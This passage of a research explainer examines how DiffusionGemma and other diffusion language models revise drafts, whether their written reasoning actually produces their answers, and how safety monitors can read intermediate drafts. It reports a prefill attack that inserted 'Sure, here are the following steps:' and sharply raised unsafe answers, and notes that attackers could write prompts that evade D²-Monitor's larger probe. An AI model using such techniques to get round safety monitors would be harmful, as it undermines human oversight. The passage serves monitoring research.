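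Guesses that settled early weren't reliably correct. In the run that Lu examined in detail, guesses that never changed after the first step matched the original about 62% of the time. The match rate fell to about 31% for guesses that settled in steps 5 to 9 and rose to 49% for those that settled later.

For someone reading a draft, the order of word types matters more than the small differences in timing. Numbers and nouns show what a sentence is about, but function words can determine what it says, as the late "not" did in the example of the two trains.

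## What does an overwritten draft show about how the answer was reached?

When a model replaces one answer with another, it may have corrected a mistake. Examples from DiffusionGemma suggest that the discarded text may also have been a value the model needed for a calculation, or one of several candidates for the same positions. The drafts look alike in all three cases, because one token leads at a position and a few steps later another does.

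Most of these examples track the model's most probable token at each position, not the tokens the sampler accepted. The "overwritten" text is therefore a guess that became less probable than another token, and the sampler may never have revealed it. It can still affect the next step through self-conditioning.

### Was 9 a mistake?

In the square-numbers example from Engels and colleagues, DiffusionGemma's leading answer changed from 9 at step 4 to 8 at step 7, with much higher confidence. Between those steps, the model completed its reasoning, in which it took the square roots of 400 and 800.

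Engels and colleagues treat 9 as an error, but whether it is one depends on whether "between" includes the endpoints. The squares of 21 to 28 lie strictly between 400 and 800, which makes eight. But 400 is the square of 20, so including it gives nine. The change from 9 to 8 could have corrected a miscount or switched from one reading of the question to the other. The 9 could also have been a rough guess, since 12 was a leading candidate one step earlier. We can't tell which from the draft at step 4, because its reasoning was unfinished.

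It is also unclear what caused the change. The summary post *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* describes the model as listing the squares and then altering its earlier answer. The timing fits the reasoning having led to the correction, but each step is also another full pass through the network, so more computation might have improved the answer whatever the written reasoning contained. An experimenter could test this by holding random tokens in the reasoning positions, clearing their self-conditioning vectors and letting the model continue. If 9 still became 8, the correction did not depend on the written reasoning.

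The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has two examples in which the discarded answer was clearly wrong. In one, the prompt asks for 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. The correct result is 7 × 8 − 81 = −25. DiffusionGemma's leading answer changed from −1 to −15 to −25 over a run of five steps. The printed solution goes through 121, 11, 8, 56 and 81, but neither wrong value appears in it. Only the drafts show that the model considered those values, and they don't show where the values came from.

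DiffusionGemma's parent model, the autoregressive Gemma 4, also began with −1. It then worked its way to −25 and had to add a correction. Since both models started with the same wrong number, −1 may be a quick estimate that DiffusionGemma inherited.

The other example is a puzzle about a frog trying to cross a 25-foot pond in hops of exactly 5 feet. A lily pad at 20 feet sends it back to the 5-foot mark, so it never reaches the far side. DiffusionGemma first favoured "Yes" and changed to "No" within a run of six steps. Gemma 4 began with "Yes" and then gave an explanation that contradicted it.

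### Did the model need the digit 3?

In the "Gold" task described earlier, DiffusionGemma often wrote a final digit 3 and later replaced it with "Gold", as the prompt required. If the sequence is 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, the finished text should read "5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34". To get 21, the model has to add 8 and 13, but the finished text doesn't contain 13.

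Engels and colleagues call the 3 "causally necessary" for generating the later numbers, which stabilised before "Gold" replaced the 3. If they are right, the 3 was correct and useful, and the model removed it only because the prompt required a different symbol. The omission is harmless here because anyone who knows the rule can work out that "Gold" stands for 3. It would matter more if the finished text gave no clue to the missing value.

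The evidence for the "causally necessary" claim is the order of events in the drafts. Engels and colleagues add that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, can't do the task without written reasoning, which suggests that intermediate results help. But they report no experiment that removed or changed the 3.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model's written reasoning as necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. This test is needed because the reasoning may match the answer even when the model computed the answer directly from the prompt. In the illustration, an experimenter would change 13 to 14 in the draft, and would also have to change the self-conditioning vector at that digit's position, which would otherwise still favour 3. If the next number became 22, the model was using the digit on the canvas; if it stayed at 21, the model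 got it another way, such as by adding 5 and 8 again inside the network.

Even a change to 22 would show only that the model used the digit, not that the digit was necessary. A run that put "Gold" in place from the start and still got the later numbers right would show that the 3 isn't always necessary. Engels and colleagues write that the model "often" solves the task by writing the 3 first, so it may sometimes solve it another way. Their claim that the 3 was necessary covers only the run they show.

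*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It examines Coconut and CODI, two models that do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had decoded arithmetic results from such vectors and taken them as evidence of how the models reason. The same patterns also appeared in control models that lacked the feedback loop or the training schedule thought to produce them, and they did not always affect behaviour. This doesn't refute the claim about "Gold", since DiffusionGemma is a different kind of model and the 3 is an ordinary token, but the evidence for that claim is of the same kind, a plausible value that appears at the right moment.

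### How one palindrome displaced another

A follow-up study posted on a research forum intervened in DiffusionGemma's drafts. The experimenters asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are in the same order forwards and backwards. For the first few steps the draft read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." It then changed to "All for one and one for all" and stayed that way.

The study treats the two phrases as competing completions, but only the second is a palindrome. The first becomes "All fall leaves when fall leaves all" when read backwards. The first phrase was therefore both a losing alternative and a failed attempt, so one overwritten draft can belong to more than one category.

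The probability of the second phrase started near zero and grew while the first was still the readable text. The experimenters could prevent the switch by removing the second phrase's probability from the distribution that passes between steps. That early probability therefore helped the second phrase replace the first, although someone who read only the most probable tokens would not have seen it.

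This experiment changed the phrase the model kept, so it doesn't show what the discarded phrase contributed. Both phrases begin and end with "all", and the discarded one may have supplied that pattern or had no effect. Removing the discarded phrase early and checking whether the other still appeared would help distinguish these possibilities. A control would remove the same amount of probability from unrelated words, to test whether any disturbance of that size prevents the switch.

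In another test, the experimenters asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Its usual answer was "G, J". They gave H some extra probability at the first position but kept G in the lead. One step later, the leading token at the second position changed from J to K, which is three places after H. Across the letters they tried, boosting a letter at the first position mainly raised the probability of the letter three places later at the second. When they boosted several letters at once, the effect still appeared more often than chance would predict.

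A candidate can therefore influence other positions without ever being the top candidate at its own. But the experiment measured the response at the next step, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would reach the finished text. The experimenters also found no significant effect when the task involved multiplication or absolute values instead of a fixed shift.

Lower-ranked candidates seem to matter little on ordinary benchmarks. When Engels and colleagues restricted the self-conditioning vectors to tokens with a probability of at least 0.03, DiffusionGemma scored as well as before on their tests of maths, science and code. The follow-up study kept only the most probable token at each position, and performance largely held up with up to 96 steps instead of 48 and a stricter limit on accepting tokens. These results are averages, so an alternative could still have been important on individual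 problems.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

An overwritten answer suggests that the reasoning had some effect on it. If the answer never changes, the reasoning may have been irrelevant, because a diffusion model could settle on an answer first and then fill the space before it with reasoning that fits.

*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives a masked diffusion model separate regions for the reasoning and the answer. Given a question and its answer, the model can then fill in reasoning that connects them. Good reasoning in a finished text is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to find the answer.

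The follow-up study tested how much DiffusionGemma's answers depend on the reasoning printed with them:

1. The experimenters replaced a share of the reasoning positions with random tokens and pinned those tokens at every step, so that the model could not repair them.
2. They recorded how often the answer changed, using runs with the model's own reasoning pinned in place as the baseline, and averaged the result over different shares.
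3. In normal runs, they recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing and took the median of five random seeds.

The problems came from four groups: questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains that require computing a value and then transforming it. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty using only the problem and its correct answer, without DiffusionGemma's response.

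Answers to easier problems tended to settle earlier and to survive damage to the reasoning, and these two traits were also correlated with each other. In one run per problem, the experimenters also compared the entropy of the answer with that of the reasoning. Answers that depended little on the reasoning became certain before it did, while those that depended on it more became certain only afterwards.

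This fits the suspicion that the printed reasoning for an easy problem is often an explanation added afterwards. Engels and colleagues similarly propose that if an answer converges in one step and its justification takes many more, the model probably used shallower reasoning than the text implies. Autoregressive models may also write out reasoning for answers they have already reached. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how a model's predicted answer changes as it writes its reasoning, and counts the tokens it writes after the answer stops changing.

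The correlation could also arise because the model may be less certain of its answers to hard problems. An uncertain answer would both settle later and change more easily after any disturbance, and random tokens disturb the model as well as removing information. To separate these two effects of random tokens, an experimenter could pin them in an irrelevant passage of the same length, or replace the reasoning with a coherent argument for a different answer. If the answer changed to match the new argument, the model would clearly be using the content of the reasoning.

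An answer that doesn't change is also ambiguous. The undamaged part of the reasoning may have been enough, or the model may have solved the problem another way once the reasoning was unusable, even if it would have used that reasoning in a normal run.

An answer can also stay the same because the intervention failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of written reasoning in language models, reports an attempt to push a model's internal state toward a different answer. The push changed none of 400 answers, even at the answer position, where the experimenters expected it to work. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether the state controls the answer. The random tokens in DiffusionGemma's reasoning did change answers on some problems, so its stable answers on easier problems are more informative than those 400.

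Findings on other diffusion models conflict. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that masked models keep their accuracy when the prompt asks for the answer first. It attributes this to the sampler, which reveals confident tokens first, so much of the reasoning appears before the less certain answer. But Yeom and colleagues found that on MATH-500, LLaDA usually fixed its answer before the typical reasoning token. MATH-500 problems are hard, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The prompts and sampler settings may matter too.

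### How can a discarded token shape the final text?

Each denoising step starts from the state that the previous step produced, so a token can affect predictions at other positions before it is overwritten. Overwriting it does not undo the changes it has already caused there.

The 9 in the squares example may have shaped the final text even though its value was discarded. It became the top prediction as the model settled on a one-digit answer and fixed the position of the later text, and the 8 then replaced it without moving that text. The 9 may have helped to fix this layout, but Engels and colleagues did not test this, and the layout could have settled for another reason.

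Survival and influence need separate measurements. Suppose an experimenter restarts the "Gold" example 100 times from a draft that contains 13, and another 100 times from the same draft with 14 in its place. The next number is 21 in 90 runs of the first set and in 30 of the second:

influence of the 3 = 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points

If the final text keeps the 3 in only 5 of the first 100 runs, the digit is strongly binding but has a survival rate of just 5%. The full stop in the first section's train example is probably the opposite case, weakly binding but usually kept.

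The repeated runs are necessary because two runs from the same draft can differ without any intervention. The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. In an exploratory test, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* swapped a model's internal state for one from another run. The swap greatly changed which value the model was about to mention, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The study didn't define in advance how small a change would count as no effect, so it doesn't claim that the answer was independent of the state. Still, a value in a draft may influence the next few words much more than the eventual answer.

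*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explaining an intermediate state, such as the appearance of 9 at step 4, from identifying which denoising stages contributed most to the final output. A good explanation of the 9 might refer only to the prompt and the first three steps, and would not show whether the 9 affected the finished answer.

### Why don't these cases show how often each kind occurs?

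The experimenters chose or designed these tasks to make unusual behaviour visible. The squares and arithmetic prompts ask for the answer before the reasoning, which gives the model a reason to revise an early guess. The "Gold" prompt requires the model to hide a digit that it may need. The follow-up study searched for a task in which a lower-ranked candidate would matter and found the palindrome. These tasks don't show how many ordinary responses could have included the same behaviour but didn't.

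Engels and colleagues list as open problems how often these behaviours occur and what kinds of prompt trigger them. They also ask how often the model writes an answer first and justifies it afterwards.

An estimate would need a random sample of ordinary prompts and a log of every leading guess that the model later replaced. Researchers could identify errors by checking some discarded answers against a known solution. To find working values, they would have to change the discarded token and rerun the rest of the canvas many times. They could limit the computation by doing this for a random subset of replacements. One replacement would also have to count in several categories, since the failed palindrome was both an error and a losing alternative.

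## What can a monitor infer from a draft that may still change?

Suppose a bank's chatbot must not promise customers a "guaranteed return". Halfway through a reply, the draft reads "This fund offers a guaranteed return of 5%", but the finished reply reads "This fund aims for a return of 5%." A monitor that predicted from the draft that the customer would see the forbidden phrase would have been wrong, though it could have correctly reported that the model had drafted the phrase. Stopping the run would have been unnecessary, because the model was going to remove the phrase anyway.

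A monitor can use a draft to forecast the final text, to find content that the model wrote and later removed, or to decide whether to stop the run. Revision makes the forecast less reliable, but it also means that drafts can contain content missing from the final text. The decision to stop depends on the forecast and on how harmful it would be to stop unnecessarily or fail to stop.

### How often would a flagged draft be right?

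Suppose 1% of the bot's final replies contain the phrase. The monitor reads one draft from the middle of each run. The phrase appears in 80% of the drafts that lead to a forbidden reply and in 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Draft has the phrase | Draft lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply has the phrase | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Final reply lacks it | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

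The monitor flags 278 drafts and is right about 80 of them, or 29%. A false-flag rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 99 times as many replies as the 80% does. In general,

share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of final texts with the phrase, s is the share of those that the draft reveals in advance, and f is the false-flag rate. Cutting f from 2% to 0.2% leaves about 20 false flags, and the share of correct flags rises to about 80%. Raising s from 80% to 100% while f stays at 2% would bring it only to 34%. For rare content, a monitor gains more from avoiding false flags than from catching the last few cases.

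The sampler affects the rates of both false flags and missed cases. With an ordinary masked sampler, a monitor that counts only revealed tokens raises no false flags, but it misses every case in which part of the phrase is still masked. Counting the model's guesses for masked tokens as well catches more cases but adds false flags. With a sampler that can revise revealed tokens, those tokens can produce false flags too.

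Reading more drafts can make the forecast worse. Suppose the monitor reads 12 drafts per run and flags the run when any of them has the phrase. If the drafts were independent, the false-flag rate could reach 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21%. Even if the monitor caught all 100 forbidden replies, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. Drafts from the same run resemble each other, so the real rate would probably be lower. The monitor could also reduce false flags by requiring the phrase to appear in several drafts in a row.

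### What does dropped content show?

All 198 false flags in the table are wrong as forecasts of what the model would send, but they correctly record that the phrase appeared in a draft. The bank might want to know that its model drafts the phrase about three times as often as it sends it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues measured dropped content of this kind in *Beyond Token Positions* (2026). They gave LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B harmful prompts and tracked the probability of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't". A separate model judged whether each finished answer was safe. A higher value in the last column means the refusal signal lasted longer.

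| Answers | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal word revealed | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98.0% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100.0% | 98.0% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96.0% | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 18.8 |

Here, a refusal signal in the guesses barely helps predict whether the answer will be safe, because it appears about as often before unsafe answers as before safe ones. A revealed refusal word is much more informative, since on LLaDA it is about 24 times as common in safe answers as in unsafe ones. The persistence figures also support giving more weight to content that lasts over several drafts.

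The dropped signal shows that when the model gave an unsafe answer, it had usually assigned some probability to refusing, but other words displaced the refusal before the sampler revealed it. Developers can use that information even though it doesn't predict the outcome. Using it as a warning would also require knowing how often refusal words appear in drafts of answers to harmless prompts.

Dropped content is not necessarily a mistake, as the digit that "Gold" replaced shows. In the chatbot example, "guaranteed return" could be a claim the model rejected or a common phrase that served as a temporary placeholder. From the draft alone, the monitor can infer only that the phrase was probable at a certain step.

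### When is it worth stopping a run?

Let p be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm from releasing a forbidden reply and C the harm from stopping an acceptable one. The monitor should stop the run when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm it causes, or p × H > (1 − p) × C. H must therefore be more than about 2.5 times C when p is 29%, but only more than a quarter of C when p is 80%.

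This comparison leaves out the option of waiting, which the monitor often has. If the user sees nothing until the canvas is finished, the monitor can check the finished text and block any harmful output without forecasting anything. With DiffusionGemma, stopping a typical run halfway saves only six to eight model passes, but it saves more with a sampler that takes 512 steps. Waiting is riskier if the software shows the user drafts as they form.

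Early words can also influence later ones, which is a reason to act on them before the text is complete. Wang and colleagues inserted "Sure, here are the following steps:" into LLaDA-8B-Instruct's blank canvas before the first step. This raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 93.9% when the phrase was at the start of the response, and to 29.7% when it was three quarters of the way through. In a separate test, they revealed a refusal word early if it was already the model's top guess at some position. Doing this in the first few steps made unsafe answers less common, but after step 8 it had little effect on the base models. The effects might be smaller with a sampler that can remove the inserted words.

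In *A2D* (2025), Jeung, Yoon and colleagues masked tokens in harmful responses and trained a model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position. The probability of that token then rises when the prompt or draft is harmful, so a monitor can use it as a warning at any step of generation.

The most direct test of the signal was at the first step, before there was any draft to read. The run stops if the end-of-text token's probability at the leftmost masked position exceeds a threshold. The test uses that position because a short, harmless reply such as "okay" also has end-of-text tokens further along. On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of harmful prompts six times as fast and wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast, with somewhat more wrongful refusals. The method doesn't require any draft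 word to survive, but it works only on a model with this training.

### Is DiffusionGemma harder to monitor than Gemma 4?

There is reason to expect DiffusionGemma to be more opaque than an autoregressive model, which has to turn its work into readable text after every token. DiffusionGemma can go through 48 steps before it finishes a canvas. Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between readable states. If only the finished text counts as readable, their upper bound for DiffusionGemma was 28.6 times that for Gemma 4. If the states between steps also count, it was 1.1 times. The first ratio would be about a third as large in a run of typical length, but DiffusionGemma's opacity would still depend largely on whether anyone can read its drafts.

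Engels and colleagues then measured how well a monitor performed when given the finished text, including the written reasoning, using tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In one kind of test, the experimenters add something to a prompt, such as a hint about the answer, and check whether it changes the model's behaviour and whether a monitor can tell that it did. In another, a problem can be solved only with certain named theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one.

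DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly on the six of twelve datasets used to compare them. The comparison leaves out five datasets because, on each, at least one model barely reacted to the change in the prompt. It leaves out one more, which tests whether the model lies about having read a missing chart, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved and so there was nothing to detect.

DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning on every test. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this probably made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor. It helped that its responses covered many canvases and that its reasoning between canvases is autoregressive. Engels and colleagues warn that reasoning could be harder to monitor when it fits within a single canvas, and that future models may have larger canvases.

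The score in these tests, G-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. Neither share depends on how common the content is, so the score is a poor guide to how often a flag is right when the content is rare. In the chatbot example, false-flag rates of 2% and 0.2% give similar scores, 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 and 0.80 × 0.998 = 0.798, but 29% of flags are right at the first rate and 80% at the second.

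None of these tests gave the monitor any drafts. Engels and colleagues leave this as an open question and suggest showing the monitor the most probable tokens from each step, perhaps after removing duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. Their classification of early guesses gives some reason to expect that this would leave little to read. But the filter could also hide important changes. Two digits probably count as similar, and "can" and "can't" might too, so it could remove the evidence that an answer changed from 9 to 8 or that a refusal became an acceptance.

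### D²-Monitor measures hesitation

A monitor can also read the model's internal state at each step without interpreting the draft's words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, built a detector for harmful prompts that works this way:

1. At every denoising step, it averages the model's internal vectors over all positions.
2. A linear probe, like those Lu trained, gives the average a score. A positive score means harmful, a negative one means safe, and a score near zero means that the probe can't tell.
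3. The monitor counts the steps at which the score is within a set margin of zero. These are the hesitation steps.
4. If there are few of them, the probe's verdicts at all steps go to a majority vote.
5. If there are many, a larger probe makes the decision. It reads only the shortest stretch of the run that includes all the hesitation steps.

Suppose the scores over six steps are 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1. A step counts as a hesitation step if its score is within 0.5 of zero, and more than two such steps trigger the larger probe. Steps 2, 3 and 4 meet this condition, so the larger probe classifies the prompt using those three steps. A plain majority vote would have classified the prompt as harmful, because five of the six scores are positive.

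The number of hesitation steps was a good predictor of where the simple probe would fail. The probe's F1 score was 10 to 14 points lower on runs with at least one hesitation step than on runs with none. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is averaged here over safe and harmful prompts. The difference between the runs with the fewest and the most hesitation steps was about 30 points. The next table gives F1 scores in percent for monitors on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. WildGuardMix includes many prompts designed to evade detection, and ToxicChat comes from real conversations.

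| Monitor | Parameters used per prompt | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last step only | 0.004 million | 86.6 | 76.0 |
| Linear probe, vote over all steps | 0.004 million | 87.6 | 76.6 |
| Recurrent network, all steps | 2.57 million | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| D²-Monitor | at most 0.34 million | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Separate language model (Llama Guard) | 1 billion | 89.9 | 90.4 |

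Reading every step added little by itself. On a related model, LLaDA-1.5, the vote over all steps did slightly worse than the last step alone on WildGuardMix. The gain came from sending the difficult runs to a larger probe trained on such runs. Hesitation identified those runs better than the model's uncertainty about its tokens. When half of the runs went to the larger probe, it improved accuracy on them by about 13 points if they were selected by hesitation, and by about 7 if they were selected by token entropy or confidence.

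The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 73 to 75 on ToxicChat, while Llama Guard scored 80. Liu and colleagues also point out that an attacker could write prompts that cause little hesitation and so avoid the larger probe.

The labels in these tests describe whether the *prompt* was harmful. D²-Monitor is therefore evidence that the course of a run contains useful information for a safety classifier, but it doesn't test whether anything in a draft will reach the final text. An advantage of these labels is that the classifier doesn't need the draft's words to last, because it wasn't trained to treat them as predictions of the final text.

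### Can confidence stand in for commitment?

If drafts can change, a monitor could trust only the words the model is confident about. Asaria and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma's confidence predicts correct answers. For each response, they took the entropy of the content tokens when the sampler first accepted them and combined these values into one confidence score. They then computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

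On school maths problems, the AUROC was 0.749, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.602 to 0.879. All the responses in the most confident third were correct, compared with 66.7% in the middle third and 61.8% in the least confident third. On short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.471, with an interval from 0.383 to 0.544, so confidence did not help separate correct answers from wrong ones. There were only 9 wrong factual answers and 24 wrong maths answers, so both estimates are rough.

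When Asaria and colleagues pooled the task types, the AUROC fell to 0.437, which would suggest that confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. They treat this as an artefact of pooling. If one task type has both higher entropy and higher accuracy than another, uncertainty looks like a sign of a correct answer in the pooled data, even if it is a sign of a wrong answer within each type. A monitor that uses one confidence threshold for all its traffic would be prone to the same error.

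The maths result also depends on the model and on clean input. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) recorded the confidence of LLaDA-8B's answer tokens as the sampler revealed them, then repeated the test with letters swapped in the questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, GSM8K | 76% | 0.749 |
| DiffusionGemma, short factual questions | 91% | 0.471 |
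| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 56.0% | 0.666 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K with swapped letters | 37.3% | 0.575 |

The swapped letters lowered LLaDA's accuracy by almost 19 points, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. Rescaling the scores cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.133, but did not change the AUROC because it kept the answers in the same order of confidence. A monitor can therefore have scores that are well calibrated on average and still be almost unable to tell which answers to trust.

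Other signals did better. On the questions with swapped letters, a small classifier that read LLaDA's internal vectors reached 0.665. Generating one more answer and checking whether it agreed reached 0.711, and generating ten more reached 0.842, but each extra answer required a full run. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) trained a detector on when the sampler revealed the answer tokens and how the model's confidence changed at that point. Even on the harder of its two groups of wrong answers to factual questions, the detector reached between 0.60 and 0.79. An answer's history may therefore be informative where a single confidence score is not, although these tests used LLaDA and Dream, not DiffusionGemma.

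These figures all compare confidence with whether an answer is right, but a monitor that forecasts the final text has to predict whether a word will stay. When a model locks in a wrong answer, confidence may predict that the answer will stay, but not that it is correct. Asaria and colleagues also recorded confidence only at first acceptance, which the sampler can later withdraw.

Even a measured link between confidence and survival might not apply to other removal rules. Yao's rule for LLaDA2.1, for instance, removes low-confidence words by design, so confidence would predict survival well, but only under that rule and its threshold.

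### What should the log contain?

The log has to include the sampler and its settings, because whether a word can still change depends on them. The settings include the thresholds, the temperature, the lengths of the canvas and its blocks, the maximum number of steps, and whether the sampler can reopen earlier blocks.

A monitor's log should also keep revealed tokens separate from guesses. In the refusal experiment, a monitor that mixed them would have found signs of refusal in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers. On DiffusionGemma, the log also has to separate accepted tokens from random ones. A canvas of 256 random tokens has about a 0.1% chance of including any particular token from a vocabulary of 262,000. Over 12 steps, that could add up to about 1%, which is too high for a monitor that watches for a single rare word and aims for a false-flag rate of 0.2%.

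For every revision, the log must include the step, the position, the old and new tokens, and the score that triggered the change. It must also include the finished text for comparison.

With these records, a developer can estimate how often drafts like the current one have kept their content. The estimates should be separate for each step and type of task. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends checking confidence separately by noise level, type of token and decoding step, because a model may be overconfident early in a run and underconfident near the end. Safety scores also change during a run. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that, in the first block of LLaDA's answers to harmful prompts, an internal measure of harmfulness was weak in the early steps and strong in the later ones. A threshold set for the later steps would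 therefore miss most early warnings.

The same experiment shows why a developer must choose whether to calibrate for how often a token's risk score persists or how often the token itself stays in the text. In successful attacks, 80% of the tokens that scored as risky when the sampler revealed them still did so 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. All the tokens remained, because this sampler doesn't revise, but the model's representation of them changed as the surrounding text filled in.

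Testing a monitor for rare content takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is no higher than 0.2%, a developer needs about 1,500 harmless runs with no false flags. The same runs can test every step, since each provides drafts from all of them, but each type of task needs its own 1,500. Six types would therefore require about 9,000 runs, which would take less than 14 hours on one H100 processor at the speed of Asaria and colleagues' study. It is harder to estimate what share of forbidden replies the drafts reveal in advance. If 1% of replies contain the forbidden phrase, 9,000 runs would include only about 90 examples, and an estimate of 80% would have a margin of about 8 percentage points either way.

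A developer has to repeat this work after any change to the sampler. *Thinking Out of Order* notes that its measure of when a token settles depends on the schedule and the remasking strategy. Turning on editing in LLaDA2.1 would matter more, because revealed words that had been fixed could then change. D²-Monitor still outperformed other monitors when Liu and colleagues changed the number of steps, the answer length and the rule for choosing which tokens to reveal. However, none of the rules they tried withdraws a revealed word, so these tests don't cover a switch to a sampler that revises. Liu and colleagues describe calibration for a new version of a model as an open problem.

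### What does it cost to keep and read every step?

The drafts take little storage if the log leaves out most of the probabilities. For one DiffusionGemma canvas over 12 steps, the tokens alone take about 12 kilobytes, and the eight most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, take about 150 kilobytes. The full set of probabilities would take about 1.6 gigabytes, because each step produces 67 million of them.

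Reading the drafts is the larger expense. The 12 drafts of one canvas contain 3,072 tokens, compared with 256 in the finished text, and including eight candidates per position would bring the total to almost 25,000. Engels and colleagues call this a practical limitation of their approach, because having a language model read every step makes the prompt much longer and more expensive. A LLaDA run with 512 positions and 512 steps would produce over 262,000 tokens. But if its sampler never revises a token, a 512-entry list of the tokens in the order they were revealed contains the same information, except for the guesses.

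A simple phrase search can reduce how much text a language model has to read. In the chatbot example, the search flags drafts in 278 of 10,000 runs. If the model reads every finished reply but reads all 12 drafts only for the flagged runs, it processes about 3.4 million tokens instead of the 30.7 million needed to read every draft. The monitor still catches all 100 forbidden replies because it checks the finished text. However, it misses content that was dropped from drafts in the other 9,722 runs, including anything the phrase search wasn't designed to find.
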